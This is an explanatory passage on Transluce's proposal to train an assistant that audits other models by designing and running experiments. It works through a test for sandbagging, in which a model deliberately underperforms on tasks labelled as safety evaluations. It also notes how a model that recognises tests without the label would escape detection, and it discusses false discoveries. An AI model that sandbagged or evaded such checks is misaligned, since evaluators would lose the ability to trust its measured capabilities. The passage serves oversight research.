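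Transluce, an AI research organisation, wants to automate the questions as well. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) sets out a plan to train an assistant that answers questions about another model. The assistant would first learn to predict the results of a very large number of experiments on that model. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers would then teach it to solve harder problems, and a final stage would teach it to turn questions in ordinary language into experiments.

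Each experiment is a short Python program that changes something, such as the prompt, the activations or the weights, and measures the result. To look for sandbagging, for example, a program generates 20 tasks of one type and gives each to the subject twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation. Another model rates the answers from 0 to 10:

*gap = average rating without the label − average rating with it*

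The program reports sandbagging if the gap is above 1.5. The assistant has to work backwards and propose types of task for which this will happen. A person can then run the program and see whether the assistant was right, without having to trust its reasoning or understand its activations.

Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because running a program always gives its true output. But the program may not measure what its name suggests. Labelling tasks as tests might make the subject more cautious without making it sandbag. A subject that recognises the tests without the label would underperform whether or not they were labelled, and so show no gap in performance. A person therefore has to check the code as well as the result.

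Searching also produces false discoveries. Suppose that ratings vary with a standard deviation of 2, that they are independent, and that the label has no effect. The gap then has a standard error of

*√(2²/20 + 2²/20) ≈ 0.63*

and exceeds 1.5 by chance about 0.9% of the time. An assistant that tried 1,000 types of task would find about nine that seemed to show sandbagging. Running the program again on new tasks would eliminate nearly all of them.

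If the assistant reports finding no sandbagging, a person can rerun its failed attempts but can't tell whether a better assistant would have succeeded. Transluce could estimate how much the assistant misses by planting behaviours in subject models and counting how many the assistant finds, though natural and planted faults may not be equally easy to find.

Transluce also wants to build much of its training data from existing papers, a use the researchers probably didn't intend. It would turn the papers' experiments into programs and run them on the subject model. An experiment designed for Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-2 could then run on a new model, even if the original finding no longer holds there.
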